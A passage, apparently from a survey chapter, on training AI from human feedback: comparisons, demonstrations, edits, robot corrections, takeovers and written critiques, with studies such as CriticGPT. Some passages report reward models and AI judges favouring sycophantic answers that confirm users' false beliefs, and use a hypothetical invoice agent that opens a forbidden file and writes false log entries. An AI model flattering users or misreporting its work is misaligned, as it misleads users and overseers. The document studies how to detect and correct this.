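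Overseers can at least choose carefully which pairs to compare. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) found that models trained on carefully selected pairs did better than models trained on the same number of pairs chosen by a standard rule. But when Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare the pairs on which their reward models disagreed most, the trained models did worse on some tasks than with random pairs.

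### Length, agreement and style

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons used to train popular reward models. When only one answer contained a list, people chose it 65.5 percent of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. These figures alone don't prove bias, since a list may make an answer clearer.

The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one quality while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and compared the choices of people, reward models and AI judges. The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 percent of the time. Across all five qualities, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases, most often over jargon and vagueness. They agreed with people more about lists.

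Estimates vary on how much people themselves favour longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that this preference was consistent but modest, and that length alone did not reliably predict which answer people chose.

Agreement with the user is a more serious problem because it can reinforce false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". A language model then wrote 64 replies to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

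Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias may be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the mistake. If so, using a different judge would help, but they have not tested this. They also see their results as a reason to replace human preferences with rules or AI judges. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues tested leading models of early 2025 as judges, the models preferred the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

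*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, so checking whether they agree won't reveal it. A better check is to change one quality of an answer and see whether the preferred answer changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues used pairs of answers that differed in this way for training as well as testing, and labelled the answer that exaggerated the quality as worse. This reduced disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

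Correcting one bias can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. The researchers also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases, and none had reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. They recommend testing the newly trained model's outputs for several biases at once, because a reward model can pass every test on old answers and still reward the wrong quality in new ones.

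## What do demonstrations, edits and physical guidance reveal?

When the invoice agent skips the same check in every run, choosing between its runs cannot reveal the fault, because no run includes the check. The overseer can supply the missing behaviour herself by demonstrating it, editing the agent's work or, if the system is a robot, pushing it. This demands more of her than choosing does, because she has to produce at least some of the better behaviour.

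### Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning

*Imitation learning* treats each step of a demonstration as a worked example. The system records the situation and the overseer's action, then learns to predict the action from the situation. Instruction tuning trains language models the same way.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain a person's actions, then trains the system to score well on it. The system can apply that function in situations where the person never acted. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that has learned to move closer to one table and therefore also moves closer to a second.

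Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that scoring every run zero makes any demonstration optimal. The exponential choice rule deals with this extreme case. With equal scores, the overseer would be choosing at random among the 6²⁰ ways to carry out the agent's 20 steps, and the run she demonstrated would have a probability of about one in 3.7 quadrillion. A reward function that favours her run makes it far more probable.

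### What one demonstration rules out

If the overseer always picks the best option, her demonstration is at least as good as every other run she could have performed, and not just one other run as in a comparison:

r(demonstrated run) ≥ r(any other run).

For the invoice agent, that is one inequality for each of the 3.7 quadrillion alternatives, although most of these inequalities are redundant.

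In the rug example, a demonstrated path shows that the person wants to reach the goal. According to Jeon and colleagues, it also shows that she wants to keep the rug clean, because she could have taken a path that grazed it. It doesn't show how much each aim matters to her, because a person who cares slightly about the rug and a person who cares a great deal may both walk around it.

Systems can't compare a demonstration with every alternative, so they use a sample. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trained reward models to score each simulated demonstration above random behaviour. This worked better than using other imperfect runs for comparison.

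A demonstration doesn't show what the demonstrator would do in situations she never faced. If no supplier sent a duplicate invoice in the month she recorded, an imitator has no example of how to handle one, and 50 more recordings of months without duplicates would not help. Inverse reinforcement learning may fill the gap if the system already represents something relevant, such as the total amount overpaid, and her other choices show that she cares about it.

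A demonstrator's omissions are also hard to interpret. Suppose she never opens a forbidden file. If the file would have saved her an hour, avoiding it is good evidence that she objects to opening it. If the file was no use to her, she would have left it closed anyway, so the agent learns nothing about whether opening it is allowed.

### How small copying errors compound

An imitator trains on situations that a competent demonstrator reached. A mistake may take it into a situation the demonstrator never reached, where it is more likely to make another. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that if the imitator errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator visits, its expected number of errors over T steps can grow in proportion to εT². If every mistake were recoverable, that number would grow only in proportion to εT.

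Suppose the invoice agent has a 1 percent chance of making an error at each step, and an error leaves the accounts in a state so unfamiliar that the agent gets every later step wrong too. It would average 2.0 errors over 20 steps and 7.2 over 40, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 if it could recover immediately. Doubling the length of the task more than triples the errors when the agent can't recover, even though it copies familiar steps just as accurately.

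In *π∗0.6* (2025), an account of one of its models, the robotics company Physical Intelligence blames these compounding errors for the unreliability of robots that only imitate. It is not hard to get such a robot to succeed half the time, but very hard to get it to succeed every time. According to the company, systems that produce a fixed output, such as a written answer, suffer less because their mistakes don't change the next situation they face. By that reasoning, a language model that makes payments or edits files is closer to the robot.

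Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011. The system attempts the task, an expert labels each situation it reached with the action she would have taken, and these labels join the training data for the next attempt. They tested it on a racing game. Extra laps driven by the expert did not improve an ordinary imitator, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of the new method, the learner no longer left the track.

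In this case, which situations the expert covers matters more than how many hours she spends. A model trained only to imitate good laps doesn't learn how to recover from mistakes, however many laps it is trained on. The expert can teach recovery directly by labelling the correct action as the car starts to drift towards the grass.

### The demonstrator's ceiling

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in the paper *π∗0.6* that an imitator can be at best as good as its demonstrations. If the overseer takes four minutes to process an invoice, an AI that copies her perfectly will take four minutes too. If she doesn't know that a supplier's bank details need checking, her demonstrations will never include the check.

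A system can correct for random mistakes in demonstrations by combining several attempts. Adam Coates, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng recorded an expert pilot flying aerobatic manoeuvres with a model helicopter. Each attempt had different errors, so the researchers could estimate the path the pilot intended. In 2008 they reported that their autonomous helicopter flew better than the pilot had in the demonstrations. This method would not remove a fault that the pilot repeated every time.

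People can also rank demonstrations by quality. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2019), Daniel Brown and colleagues trained a reward model to give higher scores to better-ranked demonstrations, using the same formula as for pairwise comparisons. The reward model learns what changes between poor attempts and better ones, so a system trained on it can continue that improvement beyond the best demonstration. On several video games and simulated robot tasks, the trained systems often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

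A follow-up study did not use a human ranking. The researchers trained an imitator, added increasing amounts of random noise to its actions and assumed that noisier runs were worse. That assumption is reasonable for a task where precision helps, but adding noise can't produce an improvement that the demonstrator never discovered.

Extrapolation is also risky, because if the reward model has learned to reward the length of a log instead of its quality, training will push the agent towards logs far longer than any the overseer wrote. As with comparisons, a person who ranks demonstrations can help train a system to do the task better than she can, but only as far as she can still judge the results.

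### What an edit proves

An edit starts from the system's own behaviour so, unlike a demonstration, it always concerns a situation that the system reached. It also shows where the fault is and how to fix it. If the overseer can change one of the invoice agent's 20 steps to any of five other actions, she has 100 possible edits, so her choice carries up to 6.6 bits, as much as naming the fault.

But it proves only that she considers the new version better:

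r(edited version) ≥ r(original).

Jeon and colleagues treat a person's improved trajectory as one she prefers to the original. She may have stopped editing because the result was good enough or because she ran out of time. Any fault she left in place is in both versions, so it cancels out of the comparison, just as a fault shared by two runs does.

Corrections do not always improve the original. Real editors sometimes replace a correct figure with a wrong one, but *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* kept only the corrections that scored higher than the original in its simulations.

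*Coactive learning*, which Pannaga Shivaswamy and Thorsten Joachims developed, makes use of edits without assuming that they are perfect. The system proposes something, such as a list of search results, and the user returns a version that is somewhat better. The system describes both versions by their features and adjusts the weight it gives to each feature:

new weights = old weights + features of the edited version − features of the original.

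Suppose the invoice agent drafts reminders to suppliers, and the overseer cuts one from 12 sentences to 7 and adds the invoice number. The weight on the number of sentences falls by 5, so the next draft will be shorter, and the weight on including the invoice number rises by 1. In practice, the system would first put the features on a common scale, because otherwise length would outweigh everything else.

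Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that the user does not have to supply the best version. If each edit closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the proposal and the best version, the average shortfall over T rounds is at most proportional to 1/(α√T). Closing half of the gap with each edit, rather than a tenth, reduces this limit to a fifth, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. The proof assumes that the features capture everything the user cares about. If she shortened the reminder because its tone was rude, but tone is not among the features, the system learns that she likes short reminders.

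### Learning from edited text

In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), Ge Gao and colleagues had a language model compare its draft with the user's edited version and describe a preference that might explain the changes. When a similar document came up later, the system retrieved the descriptions from the most similar earlier cases and added them to the model's instructions. The model's parameters stayed the same and the inferred preferences were stored as text, so the user could read and correct them.

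The researchers tested the method on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 simulating a user whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document. They measured the user's effort by *edit distance*, which is how much text must change to turn the draft into the final version. The method required less editing than the alternatives they tried. But the simulated user edits every draft according to fixed preferences, while a busy person may accept a poor draft or rewrite a good one.

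Edit distance also measures the effort of an edit rather than its importance. Adding the one word "not" to "we have received your payment" reverses the meaning, while reordering three paragraphs for style changes far more text.

Dipendra Misra and colleagues later used edits to fine-tune the model itself. An edit can serve as an example to copy, as a preference for the new version over the old one, or as a penalty that grows with the size of the change. They proved that the best of these options depends on the user, the data and the model. A procedure that combined them did better than any one alone in settings adapted from those of Gao and colleagues.

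Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had professional writers edit 1,057 paragraphs written by language models and sort the problems into seven categories, including clichés and unnecessary explanation. The researchers later trained reward models on edited writing and used them to select among drafts. Nine experienced writers preferred the selected text 66 percent of the time, so the reward models had learned something that other writers also valued. But skilled editors are expensive, and these editors judged style more than facts.

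For the invoice agent, demonstrations and edits to the finished record expose different things:

| Fault | What a demonstration shows | What an edit shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | The right amount for that invoice | Which entry was wrong, and the right figure |
| Wrong account | The right account for that supplier | Which payment was wrong, and where it should have gone |
| Skipped check | The check, unless she does it in her head | Where the check belongs, if she notices that it is missing |
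| Forbidden file | Nothing, if the file was no use to her | Nothing, if she edits only the payments |
| False log entry | A truthful log of her own run | The true entry, if she knows what happened |

### From a push to a new reward estimate

Suppose a robot is carrying a mug to a table, and a person beside it pushes its arm down because she thinks it is holding the mug too high. Many robots give way to a push like a spring and return to their planned path as soon as they are released, so she would have to keep pushing until the task was over.

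Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as evidence that the robot had the wrong aim. Their robot responds in five steps:

1. It plans the path that scores best under its current reward estimate, which gives a weight to each feature, such as the mug's closeness to the table.
2. It measures the force of the push at one moment.
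3. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push. Neighbouring points move too, which gives a smooth curve with the same start and end.
4. It compares the features of the bent path with those of the original and changes its weights to match.
5. It plans the rest of the task again with the new weights.

The two central steps are

bent path = planned path + μA⁻¹U

and

new weights = old weights + α(features of bent path − features of planned path).

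U is the push, μ sets how far the path bends, and A determines how the bend spreads to other points. In the second formula, the learning rate α sets how much the robot learns from one push. If the planned path scores 0.2 for closeness to the table, the bent path scores 0.5 and α is 1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.3. The robot then keeps the mug lower after she lets go.

The second formula has the same form as the update in coactive learning, but Bajcsy and colleagues derived it differently. They assumed that people choose pushes by the exponential rule, weighing a better path against their own effort, and added a preference for keeping the new weights close to the old ones. The effort term drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights. The resulting approximation is fast enough to run while the arm is moving. In a simplified simulation by Losey and colleagues, it fell short of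 the ideal path by 0.62 on a standardized scale, compared with 0.55 for a fuller calculation that would be too slow for a real arm.

Replanning from new weights is more efficient than keeping the bent path. In another of their simulations, a robot that replanned learned to avoid carrying coffee over a laptop after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path each time needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

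Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on ten people with a seven-jointed robot arm. The robot began with the wrong aim in each of three tasks: it let a cup tilt, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Participants tried each task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that sprang back to its original path. The learning robot needed significantly less force and less time in contact with the person, and its path was closer to the desired one. Participants also rated both robots on seven-point scales, where a higher score is better:

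| Rating | Robot that sprang back | Robot that learned |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was predictable | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The difference in predictability could easily be due to chance. One participant said that after a hard push, the learning robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". The person can feel the arm move but can't see which weight has changed, so physical guidance is a better way to respond to the robot than to observe it.

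The study's conditions favoured the method. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers showed them the correct path beforehand. Each task had only one unknown weight, for a feature already in the robot's model.

### Side effects of a push

Pushing a robot arm usually changes more than the person intends. The arm has many joints, and someone with two hands can control only a few at once. If she presses the arm down to lower a cup toward the table, the cup may also tilt. A robot that learns from every change will infer that she wants the cup tilted.

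Losey and colleagues tried a simple remedy in which the robot updates only the weight on the feature that the push changed the most. If a push moves the closeness score by 0.3 and the tilt score by 0.1, the robot changes the weight on closeness and leaves the weight on tilt unchanged. In simulation, a clumsy person who tended to pull the robot towards herself had to correct it on an average of 3.56 time steps under this rule, compared with 5.24 when the robot updated every weight.

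In a study with 12 people, updating one feature at a time led to a more accurate final reward estimate when the robot had both the height and the angle of the cup wrong. When only the height was wrong, this rule protected the correct angle, but the robot learned the height less well. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned. The rule did not significantly reduce the force they used or the time they spent pushing.

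The rule can also pick the wrong feature. If a person's push is meant to lower the cup but tilts it more than it lowers it, the robot learns only from the accidental tilt.

A later correction can clarify an earlier one. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that people often need several connected corrections for an intricate task, and that treating each one separately loses information. For example, a person might push a robot's arm down, tilting the cup it holds, and then turn the cup upright. If the robot interprets these corrections separately, it may learn from the first to tilt the cup and from the second not to, when the person wanted the cup lower but still level.

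In physical guidance, a push gives no evidence about whether the person cares about reaching the goal, because it bends the robot's path without changing the start or end. The method also can't learn preferences about timing, such as a wish for the robot to slow down near a child. And the person has to be able to reach the robot, react before it finishes and move it by hand, so she can give almost no feedback to a robot that is built to resist her or that completes the task in half a second.

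### Pushes that no known feature explains

The robot can also lack a feature altogether. Suppose its model includes distance to the table but not whether a cup is upright. When a person twists the robot's hand to level the cup, the twist also moves the hand slightly up or down. A standard learning robot can explain the correction only by the change in height, so it infers that the person has a preference about height.

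Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave the robot a way to notice this. After each push, it calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, she was probably trying to change something else. The robot's confidence in its explanation is

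β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is her push, u* is the gentlest equivalent push, k is the number of directions in which she can push and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose she pushes with a strength of 5. If the gentlest equivalent has a strength of 4.9, the difference between the squares is about 1. If it has a strength of 1, the difference is 24, and the robot's confidence is about 24 times lower.

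This is the β of the exponential choice rule, where a low value describes a person who chooses carelessly. Here, a low β can also mean that she chose carefully for a reason the robot can't represent. The robot uses β to estimate the probability that a push concerns a feature it knows, and updates less when that probability is lower. If the robot is certain that the push concerns something else, it learns nothing from the push.

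Bobu and colleagues first collected pushes from 12 people to learn what values of β to expect when the robot knew the relevant feature and when it didn't. They then tested the method on 12 people in four tasks. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, the method kept its behaviour significantly closer to what the person wanted than a fixed β did. There was no significant difference in the other two. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they did not report that the robot understood them better or did more of what they wanted. The method stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but someone still has to add the missing feature.

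The detector can miss a gap when a known feature happens to vary with the unknown one. In a related test, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies. The robot had a feature for distance from the laptop on the table but none for distance from a person. From one starting position, some of the demonstrated paths also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that avoiding the laptop was the goal. Other participants' paths ignored the laptop, which lowered the robot's confidence. More demonstrations helped only because the two distances no longer varied together.

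It can also raise a false alarm when the robot and the person define a feature differently. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. The robot added up the distance at every point on the path, so the best path by its measure dropped straight to the table and stayed there. It therefore rated these sensible demonstrations as poor, although all 12 together were enough for it to identify the right feature.

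### Human takeovers in robot training

A person can correct a large or fast robot by taking over with remote controls and demonstrating how to recover from a situation the robot got itself into. These demonstrations therefore address compounding errors the way Ross and colleagues proposed, except that the person decides when to step in.

Physical Intelligence combined takeovers with demonstrations and practice in a method called Recap. The model it trains takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a two-armed robot. Amin and colleagues describe the process:

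1. The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and types of robot, and then on demonstrations of the task at hand.
2. The robot attempts the task. An expert operator watches some of the attempts and takes over when it makes a mistake, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second model, the *value function*, learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
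4. The robot's model trains on all of the data, with each action marked as good or bad according to how it changed that prediction. When the robot is working, it receives an instruction to produce good actions.

The value function helps locate a mistake that a single label for the whole attempt doesn't reveal. Suppose it predicts that 100 steps remain in the task, and the robot then makes a grasp that takes 10 steps. If the new prediction is 80 rather than 90, the grasp was good and put the robot 10 steps ahead of schedule. If it is 130, the grasp set the robot back by 40 steps. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that can't insert part of an espresso machine because it picked the part up at a bad angle earlier.

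Adding data from the robot's own attempts more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on folding varied laundry and making espresso. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers. The success rate improved in both rounds. Output per hour fell after the first round, but after the second it was twice its starting level.

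The robot could sometimes improve without takeovers. On a simpler laundry task, two rounds of 300 unaided attempts raised output by 50 percent. In another test, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no takeovers or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. The only human signal was a verdict on each attempt, based on a strict rule about the collar. This worked because the robot already folded the shirt correctly some of the time, so its attempts included successes it could learn from.

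Amin and colleagues see takeovers mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. They found that interrupting a robot is disruptive, that even experts can't correct it consistently well, and that takeovers don't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. Practice can improve these qualities and might eventually let the robot outperform the demonstrator. Since box assembly used data from both takeovers and practice, its results don't show how much the takeovers contributed.

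Recap also relies heavily on the operator's judgement. It marks every action in a takeover as good, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but their remark about inconsistent quality casts doubt on that assumption. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, keeps this rule. If an operator recovers a dropped item by a clumsy route, the robot trains on that route as an example of good work.

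Takeover data now also come from robots at work. Physical Intelligence describes robots running its models in customers' warehouses, where people step in when a robot has trouble packing an order. Each intervention completes the order and adds training data for the next model. People correct only the mistakes they notice, so if a robot packed an order wrongly without visible trouble, the data would include no correction.

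## What do written critiques add?

An edit or a push shows what the overseer wants in the case in front of her. In words, she can also explain what went wrong and what should happen in other cases. Suppose she sends the invoice agent this comment:

> In step 14, you paid the supplier's old account because you copied the details from last year's file. Always use the current supplier list. If a supplier emails new bank details, phone them before you pay.

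The comment names the step, the kind of fault and its cause. It also sets a rule for later payments and covers a request that no supplier has made yet. She could have corrected step 14 with an edit, but the agent would then have had to guess whether she objected to the account or to the file it came from. An edit could not have covered the phone call, because there was no email to respond to.

### Tying words to behaviour

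A comment helps only if the system connects it to the right behaviour, and a vague comment rules out very few behaviours. Given 1,000 equally likely runs, an instruction that half of them satisfy supplies one bit about which run the overseer wants, while an instruction that only one satisfies supplies about 10 bits. "Be more careful with large payments" is close to the one-bit case because it doesn't specify which payments are large or what care involves.

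Longer comments aren't necessarily more specific. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compares critiques of photographs by people and by AI models. In its examples, the models wrote 83 to 179 words and the people wrote 21 to 84. But the models worked through most of a standard list regardless of what the photographer had asked. When one photographer wanted to set aside a focus problem and discuss composition, the smaller models still began with the focus.

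Training can encourage this vagueness. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), critics trained on an AI judge's preferences between critiques wrote thorough analyses with vague suggestions, while critics trained on the quality of the revised answers gave more usable advice. Judging critiques by the revisions they produce also works for human critics. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), annotators had to write critiques that led a model to the correct video caption, so they could see when a comment was too vague or incomplete.

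A clear written critique may still not give the real reason for a judgment. In a small study reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), an AI read four reviewers' comments on a scientific paper and inferred the ratings they implied as 6, 8, 6 and 8. The reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The AI may have misread the comments, or the two reviewers who gave lower ratings than it inferred may have left out what bothered them most. A system that learned only from the written reasons would miss anything the reviewers left out.

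### Teaching by telling and by showing

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, compared language with demonstration by pairing people as teachers and learners in an online game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner could see the colours and shapes, but only the teacher could see the points. In half of the conditions, the teacher could also see the colours and shapes. After each round, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. The table gives the average final scores of the 164 pairs who completed all ten rounds and took part properly.

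| Teaching method | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only points |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so chat didn't raise the average score when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw. Teachers with the full view could write that pink circles were valuable. The others had to write messages such as "top left corner is the best", which didn't help in the next round because the objects had moved.

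In *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), learners taught in words understood a rule better than learners who watched demonstrations, and their advantage grew with the rule's complexity. The study tested 208 pairs, using eight kinds of object that combined two colours, two shapes and two fills. Each kind was either good or bad, which allows 256 possible rules, or eight bits. A message such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes" specifies one of these. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. For example, someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good.

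A second experiment, with 284 pairs, hid the colours, shapes and fills from some teachers. This severely impaired teaching by language but not by demonstration. Three-quarters of the demonstrations simply earned the highest possible score, which was possible without knowing what the learner saw. At the harder of the two levels, teachers found demonstrating easy, but their learners found the task hard because they had to work out the rule themselves.

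The results suggest that critiques depend more than demonstrations do on what the overseer can observe. An overseer who sees only the closing balance can't tell the invoice agent which file it should have used, though she could still process the invoices correctly herself. The experiments allowed only one-way messages and tested simple logical rules, and Sumers and colleagues note that language and demonstrations may compare differently for physical skills. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), simulated agents that invented their own signals also gained more from language on harder tasks.

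### Critiques of summaries

AI models can also write critiques, which may help people notice flaws. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to find as many flaws as they could in summaries. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques by a model, which they could adopt or edit. Those with help found about 50 percent more flaws. They criticized 78 percent of the model's own summaries, compared with 54 percent for those working alone, and rated these summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

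To check whether labellers were just accepting false criticisms, the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Help raised the share of intended flaws that labellers found from 27 percent to 45 percent, still less than half. The people who had written the summaries judged 71 percent of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73 percent of the others, so the extra criticisms were about as accurate. However, most of the extra flaws that labellers found in the study were minor.

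Saunders and colleagues found that their models detected some problems without putting them into words. One reason, they suggest, may be that a model can identify a labeller by writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to be weak. In that case, the model has no unspoken criticism to extract. A model may also have detected a real problem that it can't put into words, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach cannot reveal such problems. An overseer could ask for a verdict as well as a critique and look more closely whenever the model rejects an answer without giving a good reason.

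A critique can also reach the correct verdict with a poor explanation. *RealCritic* (2025) criticizes an earlier benchmark for counting such critiques as good. A critic that rejects a faulty run for the wrong reason will lead the agent to fix the wrong step.

### Critiques of code

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to write critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, which gave the researchers an answer key. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

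CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. The reviewers wrote shorter reviews than CriticGPT and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.

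CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques listed more real problems but also more false ones. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, their critiques listed about as many real problems as the model's own and fewer invented ones. The reviewers often deleted comments but added them less often, so they improved the critiques mostly by removing mistakes.

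CriticGPT also reviewed training answers, most of them not code, that a labeller had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24 percent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 percent received similarly low ratings. The fourfold difference can't be attributed solely to critiques helping people notice problems, because CriticGPT also selected which answers the second person saw.

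### Code review and fact-checking since 2025

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can read a whole project and run its code. With this access, the reviewer found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. By October 2025, it was reviewing more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI.

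OpenAI deliberately lets this reviewer miss some bugs, because developers stop using a tool that bothers them too often. It aims for comments with a high expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose each comment takes five minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment that is 70 percent likely to be right, and would save an hour if it is, saves 34 minutes on average. A comment pointing out a typo, which is 95 percent likely to be right but would save only one minute, loses more than four minutes on average.

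Developers changed their code after 53 percent of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46 percent of its comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. This is a rough measure of accuracy, since a developer may act on a mistaken comment. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer less computation, its detection of known bugs fell faster in AI-written code than in human-written code. They also warn that teams might treat a review that finds no problems as a guarantee.

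The form of the help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people checking facts in 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7 percent of the sentences, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority vote of human raters. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right about 71.3 percent and the AI about 60.5 percent.

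The researchers therefore gave people those 280 sentences and tested ten forms of AI assistance. People relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. They did better with only its search results and quoted evidence, which raised accuracy across the full set from 89.3 percent unaided to 91.3 percent. The evidence stopped helping once people had improved with practice, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. On hard cases, a critique may work better if it points the overseer to the relevant passage and lets her draw the conclusion.

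### From a comment to a training signal

A critique can fix one answer without changing how the system behaves next time. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, wanted models to do better on their first attempt, before any critique. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, with a critique in between, improved the second attempt but usually did little for the first, so they developed two ways to train on the critique.

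In the method they call self-distillation, the model revises its answer and then imitates the revision:

1. The model attempts a problem.
2. A critic comments on the attempt.
3. The model tries again with the comment in view.
4. Training makes the model more likely to give a good revised answer when it sees only the original problem.

The weight on each revised answer is its score minus the average score of the first attempts. If first attempts succeed 25 percent of the time and every revision succeeds, each revision has a weight of 0.75. Subtracting the revisions' own average instead would give them all a weight of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them.

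Anything in the critique that doesn't affect the revised answer is lost. If the invoice agent corrects the account at step 14, imitating that correction won't teach it to phone suppliers who email new bank details. The model may also be unable to carry out good advice. In one example from *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a large model's critique of a story scored higher for quality than a smaller model's (9.00 against 8.33), but the model revising the story followed it much less closely (3.50 against 8.75). The smaller model asked for simple changes, such as adding a rival. The researchers picked such cases to illustrate the problem and don't claim that smaller critics are generally better.

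*LEDGE* (2026) measures both kinds of loss in correcting AI-generated images. With an ordinary critic's instructions, the corrected images scored 51.6 percent on a test of whether they matched the request. Ideal instructions raised this to 64.9 percent, but the image editor still failed to repair about 61 percent of the faulty images.

The other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict what the critic will write about its answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The model can learn from a failed attempt even if it can't produce a successful revision. It can also later critique and revise its own answers, although in the experiments the improvement levelled off after a few rounds. But the model may learn to predict that a critic will object to a skipped check without learning to perform the check. It also learns to reproduce the critic's mistakes and turns of phrase,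 since the training target is the critic's text.

Developers can also convert a critique into scores, which fit easily into existing training methods. For example, "step 14 paid the wrong account" could become a penalty at step 14. The penalty keeps the 4.3 bits that identify the step but loses the 2.3 bits that identify the kind of fault, along with any cause or general rule the critique gave. Song and colleagues object that such conversions reduce the text to the same kind of numbers used in ordinary reinforcement learning.

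*EnGRICH* (2026) preserves more of the content. It uses human critiques to train reward models that write their own critiques, and splits each model's critique into separate claims for matching. The AI that splits the critique isn't allowed to add evidence or infer a reason from the final verdict. This rule prevents the AI from inventing a better argument than the critique contained, but it can't show whether the human critics gave their real reasons.

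### Why reward alone teaches little

Song and colleagues argue that reward has two weaknesses when a model rarely succeeds. The obvious one is that learning takes many attempts. If the success rate is ε, the model needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to reliably estimate even one component of the change it should make. Before training, their learner solved a puzzle called Binary Matrix about once in 1,000 attempts.

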